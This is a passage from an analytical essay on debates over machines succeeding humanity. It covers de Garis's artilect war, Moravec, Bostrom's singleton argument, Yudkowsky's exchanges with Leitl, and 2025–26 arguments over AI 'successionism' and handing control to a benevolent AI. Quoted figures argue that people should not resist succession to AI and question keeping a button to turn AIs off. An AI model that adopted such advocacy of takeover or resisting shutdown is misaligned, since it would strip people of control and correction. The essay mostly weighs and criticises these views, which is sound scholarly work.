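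De Garis expected some people to build artilects despite the danger. For Cosmists, building them would be almost a religion, with humanity as the stepping stone to a higher form of being, and one artilect would be worth a trillion trillion people. Others would build increasingly intelligent machines without sharing that belief. Households would replace their robots every few years with cleverer ones, and the robot industry would become too large to stop easily. The United States and China would each fear that the other was developing better robot soldiers.

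He also expected military laboratories to fill up with Cosmists, because worried researchers would resign and governments would screen new recruits for enthusiasm. For illustration, if half of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers are worried, and enthusiasts replace a fifth of the worried ones each year, only about 54 worried researchers remain after ten years. This selection would make the laboratory more reckless even if nobody changed their mind.

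If that is right, the best time to stop is early. Yet in 2001 de Garis thought it was too early to stop his own work, because human-level machines were still decades away and useful robots would come first. He wanted humanity to decide when the machines became threatening, which is when he thought commercial and military pressure to keep building them would be strongest.

The Terrans would justify killing Cosmists by arguing that a few million deaths are better than billions. Suppose eight billion people are alive and killing ten million Cosmists would remove the danger. Counting only people now living, the killing would be expected to save more lives than it took if artilects would otherwise have more than one chance in 800 of exterminating everyone. Terrans who could not estimate the risk might well assume it was higher than that. But de Garis expected the war to kill billions. If it killed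 four billion, the risk would have to exceed one in two. The Terrans therefore need to believe that a quick purge would succeed, or value the survival of the species far above the number of people who die.

It is also unclear why the Terrans would need to kill the Cosmists. A government able to kill millions of them could presumably close their laboratories, seize their equipment and watch the people who knew how to rebuild it. This might fail if the Cosmists had their own country and army, but then the war would be between states and would probably have causes besides artilects.

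De Garis thought the dispute would become violent in stages. Political parties would form around it, and then people would assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans would see that they had to act before artilects or enhanced humans became too strong. If they expected a war anyway, and had an 80 per cent chance of winning it now but only a 20 per cent chance in ten years, waiting would be a mistake. The Cosmists could make the same calculation and arm themselves, which would give the Terrans another reason to hurry.

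This trap exists only if neither side can make a believable promise. Terrans would have less reason to strike if inspectors could confirm that nobody was building an artilect. In 1990 de Garis thought that only a world government could enforce a ban, and that none would exist in time. In 2008, however, he had the Terrans begin their purge by taking over a global government, which he thought likely to exist by the middle of the century. The arms race requires rival countries, so it conflicts with this scenario unless it comes first. Even then, the global government would have decades to inspect laboratories and enforce a ban, and de Garis did not explain why it would fail.

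De Garis was especially gloomy about how evenly opinion seemed to divide. At the end of his lectures he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about one person in ten to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 per cent did. However, people who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not typical of the public, and raising a hand did not commit them to anything. Many countries also divide almost evenly at elections without going to war.

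### The people in between

De Garis later added a third party, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hoped this would prevent the war, since if everyone became an artilect there would be nothing to fight over. Similarly, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, expected machines to enslave humanity soon and thought people's only hope was to become cyborgs, according to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*.

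De Garis called this kind of solution naive, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He supposed that molecular computers filling the volume of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, only about a trillionth of the child's capacity would be used for human thoughts. A Terran would think she had killed the baby and replaced it with an artilect in disguise. Unable to tell cyborgs from ordinary people, Terrans would become more frightened and launch their first strike sooner.

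The example makes the change as abrupt as possible. If people improved their brains gradually, starting with implants that restored hearing or memory, the Terrans might never find a clear point at which to start a war. Many of them would have implants themselves, or children who did. De Garis acknowledged in 2001 that most people would have some sympathy with both sides, and said he described the division in black and white for dramatic effect. Cyborgs could increase the number of people with mixed sympathies, which might make war less likely than if everyone had to choose a side.

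### The "gigadeath" figure

De Garis based his estimate of billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath", on a graph of deaths in major wars. The graph shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and billions for the artilect war late in the twenty-first century. He extended the curve through three data points across more than a century.

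He gave no formula, but a simple one produces the same result. Date each war by its midpoint, take 75 million deaths for the Second World War, and assume that the number grows by a constant percentage every year. The best-fitting curve grows tenfold every 74 years and reaches 4.4 billion in 2080. Small changes in the data move it a long way:

| Wars used | Deaths projected for a war in 2080 |
|---|---|
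| De Garis's three wars | 4.4 billion |
| The same wars, with 4 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars | 0.8 billion |
| The two world wars only | 84 billion |
| The Taiping Rebellion and the Second World War | 0.6 billion |

Four million deaths is well within the usual range of estimates for the Napoleonic Wars. De Garis's graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed about 20 million people by common estimates, as many as he gave for the First World War half a century later. Extrapolating from the two world wars alone gives ten times as many deaths as there are people.

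The best-fitting curve also gives about 680 million deaths for a war in 2020, but no war since 1945 has killed more than a few million people. De Garis could fairly answer that the curve applies only to major wars and that there has been none since 1945, but then the graph does not show how likely a major war is. Applying the curve to the artilect war also assumes that this war would belong in the series.

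De Garis did not really need the graph to show that a war could kill billions, because his own 1990 essay mentions that a nuclear war could do so. But nuclear weapons have also given governments a strong reason to avoid fighting each other, and weapons able to kill billions might have the same effect on Cosmists and Terrans.

### Critics, and what he told them

De Garis became more confident over the years. In 1990 he wrote that he envisaged a bitter, military-scale conflict. By 1999 he was calling the war "almost inevitable". A member of the Extropians' list copied that statement into the post *Artilects & stuff* and added that he couldn't agree more, with a winking face. In 2001 de Garis wrote that the war was almost certain. For his argument to hold, at least five things must happen: artilects become feasible, their goodwill stays uncertain, Cosmists insist on building them, Terrans are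 willing to kill, and neither side finds a way to stop short of war. If each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the war has about a 17 per cent chance. For a 90 per cent chance, each would have to be about 98 per cent likely.

Some critics rejected the whole subject. The roboticist Chris Malcolm (2000), in the online collection of arguments *Why robots won't rule the world*, called it silly to think that superintelligent machines will take over and was surprised that so many well-educated people believed it. De Garis often met this reaction. A literary agent called an earlier draft of his book well written but "fantastical". When he tried to interest the philosopher Peter Singer in writing about the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a genius ahead of his time.

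De Garis responded to ridicule mostly by explaining the technology, since he thought people laughed because they did not know what physics would allow. He also listed his qualifications, including a *Guinness* book of records entry for the CAM-Brain Machine, and called himself at least a "competent crank". These credentials show that he could breed circuits, but they are weak evidence that he could predict a war. To the physicist Roger Penrose and others who thought a conscious mind might need more than computation, he replied that nature builds intelligent, conscious beings out of molecules, so science should eventually be able to do the same. This is a good argument that artilects are possible, but it does not establish when they could be built.

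Goertzel took the dilemma seriously but doubted it would lead to war. He thought that if another world war came, it would be about religion, money or national pride. He expected a long argument between supporters and opponents of AI, mixed up with many familiar disputes. De Garis's account partly supports him, because in it the rivalry between the United States and China keeps the laboratories running, and that rivalry would exist without artilects.

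### Competition between people

De Garis wrote a great deal about competition, nearly all of it between people. Chipmakers race each other, robot companies fight for customers, armies try to stay ahead, and finally Cosmists and Terrans go to war. Selection among artilects appears in the 1990 essay, where experimental offspring use up scarce resources, but his argument for war depends only on the possibility that an artilect's attitudes will drift. The Terrans would have the same reason to attack even if the Cosmists planned to build a single artilect that would never copy itself.

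Human decisions therefore matter more in his forecast than in Moravec's. If the Terrans win, nobody builds artilects, and how they would compete is irrelevant. De Garis expected that if the Cosmists won, the artilects would lose interest in the Earth and leave for other stars, perhaps looking for minds like their own.

In 1997 Finney noted a contrast between de Garis and Moravec. Both described advanced machines leaving a planet that people controlled, but Moravec expected the machines to leave the Earth alone for a while as their abilities matured. De Garis expected the Cosmists to flee into space to build their artilects and the Terrans to chase them, so the Cosmists would need weapons quickly to survive.

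The difference between de Garis's and Moravec's expectations comes largely from timing. In Moravec's future, superintelligent companies already exist and support the people on Earth, who have little to gain from a war and no chance of winning it alone. In de Garis's future, the artilects do not exist yet, so the Terrans might still prevent them. His 1990 essay considered letting the Cosmists settle a distant planet and run the risk themselves, but he thought some Terran politicians would refuse because the artilects might come back. Moravec thought his own machines would eventually overrun the Earth, so a Terran who believed him would have had good reason to pursue the Cosmists.

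The opposition to AI in 2026 shares the Terrans' aim more than their methods. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, *Reason* reported in November 2026. It has not become law. De Garis thought such a movement would begin when people noticed their household robots catching up with them, but it began when few households had anything more advanced than a robot vacuum cleaner. Its supporters are using legislation, and much of the wider opposition has more immediate concerns. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures counted by CNBC, and opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. This opposition is closer to Goertzel's mixture of quarrels than to two armies. De Garis's point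 about military rivalry looks stronger. Reuters reported the same month that President Trump did not mind guardrails on AI, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

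## Would a future shaped by competition be good?

De Garis's Cosmists were willing to risk a war for the future they wanted. Moravec thought people could reach much the same future peacefully and should be glad to. He defended that view in an interview with the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism* (1995).

### The case for welcoming successors

Moravec told Platt that the robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. People would build the machines and give them their initial knowledge and goals, so human knowledge and many human priorities would carry on in them. He could not believe that anyone wanted thousands more years of the "same old human soap opera", and he expected larger minds to have more interesting stories.

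Moravec's comparison of machine successors to children is partly persuasive, because hardly anyone grieves that their great-grandchildren will think differently from them. But parents usually hope that something they care about will last, and Moravec's theory gives little assurance that it will. Among his Exes, competition determines which principles spread, so a love of music or a horror of cruelty would survive only if it helped those who had it to multiply, or at least hindered them very little.

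He also argued that nobody would force the machines on anyone. People could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later whether to upgrade to one that learns, then to one that talks like a person and wants the best for its owner, then to one clever enough to explain why its owner should not do what he was about to do. Most Extropians would have found this sufficient. Under their principles, exchange was preferable to compulsion, and More had written that he knew no test of a good result except the free choices of individuals.

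However, people would not choose every stage of the future Moravec described. He expected a wave of cyberspace to overrun the Earth, which nobody would have bought and which would reach people who had never owned a robot. When Platt asked about those who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said that they would get used to it. He also compared progress to natural evolution, as something "inflicted on people" whether they like it or not. If that is true, consent cannot justify it.

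He thought refusing to go on would be worse. Most people would starve if technology went backwards, he argued, and he repeated his claim from the 1970s that some natural disaster would eventually destroy a humanity that stood still. Starvation is a reason not to dismantle farms and factories, but a society could keep those and still decline to build its own replacement. The natural disasters he warned of are still remote.

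De Garis did not promise that people would benefit. If one artilect is worth a trillion trillion (10^24) people, as his Cosmists believed, losing humanity is a small loss. De Garis also estimated that an artilect could run 10^24 times faster than a brain. But if worth depends only on processing speed, then the graphics card that in 2025 matched Moravec's figure for a whole brain is already worth a human life, and few people would agree. A Cosmist could answer that the processing has to produce understanding or experience, but then nobody can judge an artilect's worth from its speed without knowing how much of either it has.

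### Weizenbaum, Goertzel and Fernhout

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whose Jewish family had left Nazi Germany when he was a boy, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reported the comparison without giving Weizenbaum's reasons, and also reported that the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific". The comparison is unfair to the book, because Moravec did not want anyone killed and proposed a pension for everyone. Weizenbaum may have had in mind only the idea that a superior kind of being has a claim on the future and an inferior kind does not.

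Moravec came close to that idea in 1993, when the writer Mark Dery asked him how his robots would affect society. Goertzel quoted the exchange in his essay on the Extropians. Moravec called the social effects largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that what matters in the long run is what is left over. Dery said he would not equate failed reptile species with people at the bottom of the economic ladder, and Moravec replied, "But I would."

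Goertzel thought that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he worried more about readers who might make the same argument in earnest. He imagined despots of the far future selling air by the cubic metre and citing Extropian writings to show that humans would become obsolete anyway. His friend Sasha Chislenko, a member of the circle, had once told him, half joking, that people who could not pay for air should suffocate. Yet Chislenko was generous to everyone he met, and More had written that the ideal Extropian would "exude benevolence". Goertzel thought the movement had never faced this contradiction.

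Several years earlier he had suggested to the Extropians' mailing list that compassion was an ethical universal. By compassion he meant feeling what others feel and acting for their good without asking for anything in return. He thought that complex cultures could not have evolved without it. He got some angry replies, and then the list went back to its earlier topics. If societies need compassion to work, competition among them would preserve it, but it may preserve only as much as is useful. The decency of Moravec's Exes, for example, does not extend to newcomers with nothing to sell.

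Paul Fernhout spent nine months as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A staff researcher there told him forcefully that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years. Fernhout was frightened because the researcher thought this was good, was working hard to bring it about, and had the skills to succeed. Fernhout responded in *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an essay written around 1992 and posted online in 2008.

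Fernhout's main argument uses the example of the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long that has no brain. Hydra have existed for at least tens of millions of years. They shrink when food is short, multiply quickly when it returns, and may not age at all. A bigger brain would probably harm them, because it would use energy they spend on reproducing. Fernhout concluded that intelligence and adaptedness are different, and that clever machines would not make people obsolete, just as people have not made hydra obsolete.

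He also found a flaw in the comparison with children. Parents have to die, because a human body lasts 120 years at most, but a species has no such limit. Many species have lived on beside the new species they gave rise to, and some have outlasted them. In his worst case, people live in the machines' civilisation as cockroaches live in a city. In his best case, people build self-copying space habitats designed to protect human and other life.

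The hydra shows that a species can survive alongside more intelligent ones, though Fernhout admitted that it is weaker evidence about people. Hydra survive partly because they need nothing that humans want. People and machines would both need energy, metals and land, which is why Moravec expected one to displace the other. Fernhout's point about the lifespan of species is harder to answer. If people die out after building the machines, something must have killed them or stopped them having children, and comparing them to ageing parents obscures what that was.

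Fernhout raised another possibility that Moravec did not discuss: the machines might exterminate humanity and then go extinct themselves, because nobody had tested their design over long periods. At a conference in 1988, Fernhout had shown a simulation of simple, vicious robots that copied and repaired themselves, and explained that cooperative ones would be much harder to make. After someone from the Army, which had helped to sponsor the event, patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work, he stopped working on the program.

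### A world with nobody in it

Goertzel and Fernhout defended human beings, while Bostrom was willing to see machines inherit the world and asked what kind of machines they would be. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he opposed what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. This is the view that people can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has already produced consciousness, language, science and rising incomes. Max More had reasoned this way about spontaneous order. Bostrom told a mailing list in 2004 that the essay had lain half-written since 2001.

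Bostrom's first reply was that past success may have been luck. If life began on a million planets and died out early on 99.9 per cent of them, the remaining thousand would eventually have inhabitants who studied their own history, and all of them would find unbroken progress. They would see the same record whether life nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so they could not tell from it which is true. This argument applies only to the steps that had to happen before anyone could look back, and not to the improvements of the last few centuries, since a civilisation that stagnated or collapsed would still have had historians.

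Bostrom had another explanation for those improvements. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. In rich countries it has done so because most people want far fewer children than they could have, and because human children take many years to grow up. Uploads could remove both limits, as Hanson had argued. Settling space would not help for long. Even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, its volume would grow only eightfold between its thousandth and two-thousandth year, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10^301.

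Bostrom then described two futures in which competition keeps producing cleverer and more complex things but still ends in disaster. He called the first the Mindless Outsourcers. In it, uploads learn to detach parts of their minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload can then buy time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts, hire a language module to express its thoughts, and let an executive module run its affairs. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves fall behind.

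An upload that outsources some of its work is still a person, just as someone who hires an accountant is. The loss comes when modules do all the work and only the part of the upload that wants and enjoys things is left. That part uses computing time and earns nothing, so an owner who trims it, or replaces it with a written list of goals, can reinvest more than one who doesn't. If selection continues far enough in this direction, the result is a rich and inventive society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compared its members to corporations and states, which people value only for what they do for beings who can feel.

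He said explicitly that the tragedy would be replacement by the wrong machines, not the replacement of biological humans itself, since a mind on silicon could matter as much as a mind in a brain. This is a direct answer to Moravec, whose machine successors he accepted in principle while denying that competition would produce the right ones.

Whether a future shaped by competition would be good depends on whether consciousness uses resources that a mind could do without. Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good reason to be confident consciousness will stay useful, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Members of the mailing list were less cautious. Jeff Medina saw no advantage in removing experience, and pointed out that blind people are not fitter than sighted ones. Michael Wilson replied that human subjectivity is a patchwork of evolved shortcuts, and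 that a mind without them would always do more with the same computing power. Neither had evidence from nonhuman minds. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) treats the scenario as one case of a wider pattern, in which technology removes the limits that now protect human nature. Sotala included people's inability to hand over all their thinking among those limits.

In the second future, which Bostrom called All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but have given up everything that made life worth living, such as friendship, jokes, sport and sex. They spend their time on repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Some people alive today would choose this. Sebastian Hagen, a member of the list, wrote that becoming such a mind might be "among the first things I'd do after uploading".

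Robbins had pointed out that selection rewards display among peacocks. If it did the same among machines, play and art might survive as ways to show off. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. Most display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Minds might prove their qualities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, as lenders now ask for bank statements and ignore expensive watches. And some displays are merely wasteful, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

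### What it means to lose

Bostrom called minds that are conscious and care about more than work "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. He described two ways they could lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on for ever in the same numbers but become a tiny fraction of the population as others took nearly everything else. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the matter and sunlight that the others used could have supported many more good lives.

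Winning a competition does not show that the winners deserve what they have won. Bostrom argued that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter, but nobody would think its victory a good thing. The example also answers Moravec's remark that what counts is what is left over, because selection determines which things last, and people still have to judge whether those things are worth having.

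Selection might still be avoidable if eudaemonic agents stopped their rivals from arising. Bostrom thought advanced copying could make random mutations vanishingly rare, but that this would not be enough. Minds also change when they learn, join with others or add new abilities, and nobody could foresee every result, so ruling out rivals would mean banning experiment altogether. Some people also already have what he considered the wrong preferences, and a single Hagen who copied himself would be enough to produce rivals.

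Bostrom therefore proposed using taxes and subsidies to change which types selection favors. Suppose, for illustration, that outsourcers earn 100 a year, whole minds earn 80, and there are nine outsourcers for every whole mind. A tax of 2 on each outsourcer pays for a subsidy of 18 to each whole mind, leaving everyone with 98. If both types reinvest equally, neither can outgrow the other. A ban on outsourcing would leave everyone with 80, which is why Bostrom preferred taxes to bans. He did not want to eliminate the outsourcers, since useful machines without feelings could make everyone else richer.

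An Extropian would ask why people who value whole minds could not simply pay for them. Bostrom doubted that private spending would be enough because:

- Property rights may fail. The more productive type would have more means to steal, or to bend the law in its own favour, and nobody yet owns the stars.
- Values drift. If a few whole minds in each century become outsourcers and none come back, the whole minds eventually disappear.
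- The survival of good lives in the far future is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

This last reason is the best reply to More's reliance on free choice, because the result is one that none of the choosers wanted.

### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

A single country could impose the tax in the example, but its average income would then be 98, while a rival that taxed nobody and supported no whole minds would average 100. The rival would grow faster, and selection would continue between countries instead of between individuals. The first country would become less important or abandon its policy, perhaps at once if its leaders foresaw this. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no competitors to overtake it if it is less productive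 than it could be.

The singleton he described could be a single machine or a dictator, but it could also be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of great powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and that includes its own enforcement. It could leave daily life mostly alone and let people experiment, as long as it could still step in when an experiment threatened its basic rules.

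This breadth makes the argument less dramatic than it sounds. If any lasting arrangement that stops harmful competition everywhere counts as a singleton, it is nearly true by definition that only a singleton can do this. The substantive claims are that the arrangement must last and that it must apply everywhere, and both are open to challenge.

If the country with an average income of 98 grows 2 per cent more slowly than its rival (4.9 per cent a year against 5), how far it falls behind depends only on how much growth is still possible. By the time the rival's economy is a thousand times larger, the taxed country has 87 per cent as much as its rival. Growth by a factor of 10^50 is about the physical limit, since it would turn a tonne of machinery into as much material as the visible universe contains. The taxed country would then have a tenth of its rival's wealth, which is still an enormous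 civilisation. If its kindness slowed growth by 10 per cent, however, it would end up 100,000 times smaller than its rival.

A local power could keep a modest policy almost indefinitely, as long as nobody robbed it and space did not go entirely to whoever arrived first. Those conditions are hard to secure, but an agreement that covered only theft and the division of unclaimed stars might meet them and leave each power to run its own affairs. Bostrom would probably call that a minimal singleton if it lasted, but governments could start on it without first creating a world authority over everything else.

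The Montreal Protocol of 1987 offers some evidence that limited agreements work. Under it, rival governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, without a world government forcing them to. An agreement about space would be harder to enforce, because a self-copying coloniser that broke it would multiply, unlike a factory that broke the protocol. The signatories would have to catch a cheat before it had doubled many times, and they could never stop watching.

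Bostrom's answer to cheating in space fits badly with the rest of his paper. He suggested that the singleton build into every coloniser a deep desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improved. Earlier in the paper he had dismissed preventing bad variants, because nobody can foresee what learning and growth will do to a mind. Keeping one desire fixed may be easier than keeping a whole character fixed, but the method would have to be extremely reliable. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, and there were a colony at each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, the singleton should expect about 100,000 defections. Bostrom added that the singleton could delay its expansion until it had mastered the technique.

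Singletons that arose around different stars might also compete with each other. Hagen thought this would rarely matter, because one civilisation would usually have a head start of millions of years and its inefficiency would make little difference.

### If the singleton is a bad one

Bostrom ended by admitting that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. In his later paper *What is a Singleton?*, he likewise wrote that singletons may be good, bad or neutral. He also said that there was no strong reason for or against assuming that competition would turn out badly, and that what to do now was a separate question.

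The danger comes from the same features that would let a singleton control evolution. Bad governments have usually ended because a foreign power defeated them, their subjects revolted or their leader died. A singleton would face no foreign powers and would prevent any internal challenge from succeeding, and a machine ruler need not die.

A democratic singleton would seem safer because voters could correct its mistakes, but the types that selection favours could take over the government meant to restrain them. An upload who copied herself a million times would have a million votes. To prevent this, the founders would have to set rules about who may vote and how many copies they may make, and stop later majorities from changing them. This would protect the founders' values, but it would also prevent voters from correcting any mistakes in those rules.

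Someone who thinks that the two disasters are equally bad should want a singleton only if it is less likely than competition to turn out permanently bad. Nobody can estimate either chance with much confidence, which favours reversible measures and waiting, unless competition is about to make some loss irreversible. Bostrom suggested that before modifying your own mind, you could give friends the power to reverse the change if they judged that your earlier self would not have approved. A civilisation might do something similar with a trial period, but someone not yet changed by its decisions would need the power to reverse them.

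### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Laura Spinney's Guardian article *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) takes up Moravec's phrase and opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they belonged to the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically, because they could upload their minds instead.

Others want AI to succeed humanity directly. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* placed him beside Moravec and quoted his view that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it. In remarks from October 2025 reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether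 parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He also said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

The button is a good objection to treating AIs purely as tools, if they turn out to have experiences. But it does not show that people should give up control, because societies don't put children in charge of armies, and they restrain adults who endanger others. Sutton's remark about DNA does not answer Bostrom's question, since a person can agree that DNA is not sacred and still want to know whether anyone will be there to enjoy the universe.

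Hanson has defended the idea of mind children on his blog since 2023. He argued that most fear of AI is really fear of the future, since biological descendants would also come to hold values that people today dislike, and would outnumber and overrule them. He counted AIs as descendants too, because they grow out of human culture. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects human values to stay the same. It is weaker against someone who can accept slow change, in which each generation raises the next, but not a replacement within one lifetime. People also disagree about whether a machine would be conscious, a doubt they don't have about human children.

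Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants developers to build a successor to humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", the subject of a symposium he held in June 2025. In an extract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he described a mind so capable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This condition avoids the worst of Moravec's position, since it could rule out a machine without feelings. But a successor that met the condition would stay worthy only if competition did not change it afterwards, and by Bostrom's argument, preventing that change requires a singleton.

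Elon Musk is an example of how views in the industry have shifted. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the desirable next step in evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. A year earlier, Musk had tweeted his hope that humanity was not just a "biological boot loader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

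Émile Torres reported in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that the psychologist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say that people should disappear, and IBTimes UK noted that he still warned about AI's risks. A few months before, Ginevra Davis had used the same image in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* without Musk's earlier regret, writing that people exist as an intermediate step.

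The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that few people held such views but that those who did were in very influential positions. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that the views appeal to people because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and seeing humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable eases the pain. That may well be how the belief spreads, but it does not show that the belief is wrong. Fear of replacement probably spreads for psychological reasons too.

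Of the arguments for replacing humans with machines, the utilitarian one depends least on feelings about evolution. If the resources that keep one human alive could support many contented digital minds, then a universe full of such minds would contain more happiness. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects this argument on the grounds that a mind has most value for a community when it brings something irreplaceable, so trillions of similar, barely happy programs would add little. It also recommends withholding significant autonomy from AIs until they have become part of human society. The objection about irreplaceability is effective against a world of copies like Hanson's, but less effective against Moravec's Exes, who are highly varied.

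Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, thinks the quarrel over "AI successionism" hides how many people expect humanity to disappear by another route. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres distinguished people who want to build entirely new beings from those who want to become posthuman themselves by uploading or merging with machines. Moravec had proposed both. Torres also doubted that ordinary people could live for long beside posthumans of either kind, who would regard them as useless and want their resources. Fernhout had expected coexistence, reasoning that large minds would have better things to do than squash people. Neither outcome is certain, but Moravec's economics supports Torres's pessimism, and Fernhout's hope depends on the machines leaving some resources alone.

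By late 2026 a milder proposal had become more prominent than succession. Its supporters want humanity to survive but to hand control of its future to a benevolent AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) wrote that she repeatedly met this view within three weeks of moving to San Francisco. One employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer handover but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended the idea, writing that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they might as well ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

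Teslo asked how anyone could be satisfied of that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when the rest of humanity would be asked. She objects to the loss of self-government, so her objection would apply even if the AI treated everyone kindly. Bostrom's list of singletons also included a democratic world government, so people could seek protection from competition without giving up self-government. That government would face the problem of copied voters, though, which an AI ruler might not.

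In late November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that he or his company supports handover. Connor Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that Amodei's writings and his colleagues' statements pointed the other way. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours handover, though this is one observer's impression and not a survey result. The idea has at least spread beyond that community. Will Marshall warned in a *Time* essay on it, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

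## Would superintelligent machines still be subject to selection?

People who hand control of the future to a benevolent AI have to trust that it, or whatever it turns into, will stay benevolent. Moravec and Bostrom both expected competition to alter minds over time. Yudkowsky thought competition would stop mattering once superintelligence arrived. He argued this on mailing lists with Eugene Leitl in late 1998 and with Perry Metzger in January 2004. By the second argument, he had given up the belief he mainly relied on in the first.

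### Leitl's ecology

Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he did not expect the Singularity to be a collection of individuals, because he thought goals converge at high levels of intelligence "just like pictures of the truth". Leitl asked whether he meant that evolution would stop, and whether he could support that.

Leitl expected machines to find the best possible computing hardware soon after the Singularity began. Programs ranging from simple, virus-like self-copiers to godlike minds would then compete to run on it. As their numbers grew, they would turn more and more matter into hardware. Leitl thought physics would keep these minds fairly small. Light takes more than eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, and a processor that performs one step per nanosecond completes about 500 billion steps in that time. A mind that had to wait for signals from that far away would think much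 more slowly than a compact rival.

Leitl also thought that evolved systems were robust because they had developed under attack, while designed systems failed as soon as one part did. Yudkowsky had remarked that if every date in the world ran through a single program, nobody would have a year-2000 problem. Leitl replied that a bug in that program would then kill everyone, and the descendants of anyone who had kept a separate program would take over. He thought a civilisation of identical minds would be just as unstable, because sooner or later part of one copy would go wrong and spread through the rest "like a brush fire".

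Yudkowsky replied by setting out the assumptions on which they differed. He believed that morality was part of objective reality, so sufficiently intelligent minds would discover the same values, just as they would discover the same physics, and would have nothing to compete over. For anyone who doubted this, he made the weaker claim that some course of action, such as expanding at the speed of light or diving into a black hole, might be so much better than the alternatives that every superintelligence would choose it. None would then out-reproduce the others, however much their minds differed.

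The weaker version faces the objection that Hanson had made to Clemmensen on the same list, that the best course depends on what a mind wants. The stronger version has other problems. A mind might understand what is right but have no inclination to do it. Minds that share a goal may also come into conflict, since two minds that each want above all to preserve themselves may fight over scarce resources. If values converge only at very high intelligence, less intelligent machines could compete for a long time first.

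Yudkowsky made the stronger argument about robustness. Leitl admired circuits that engineers had evolved on reprogrammable chips, which exploited quirks of the silicon that no human designer would have used. Yudkowsky agreed that human designs were like Lego, blocky and easy to break at any one point. He compared the evolved circuits to an arch made of tightly packed splinters, stronger than Lego in every section but upside down. He thought human designs were fragile because people can attend to only one part at a time, and he expected a superintelligence to get both the details and the whole right. That may well be so, but it does not answer Leitl's question about competition, because two superbly designed minds can still have different aims and grow at different rates.

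Yudkowsky answered Leitl's brush fire with a more mathematical argument: the complexity of an attacker that arises by chance grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so the defence against it need not grow any faster. The reasoning is that N random trials can be expected to find a particular pattern of about log₂ N bits, but not one much longer. If, absurdly, every operation were a fresh random error, a computer performing 10^30 operations a second, a figure Yudkowsky mentioned, would make about 3 × 10^46 trials in a billion years. That is enough to find a given pattern of 154 bits, or nineteen characters of text. A computer a million times larger would add only twenty bits.

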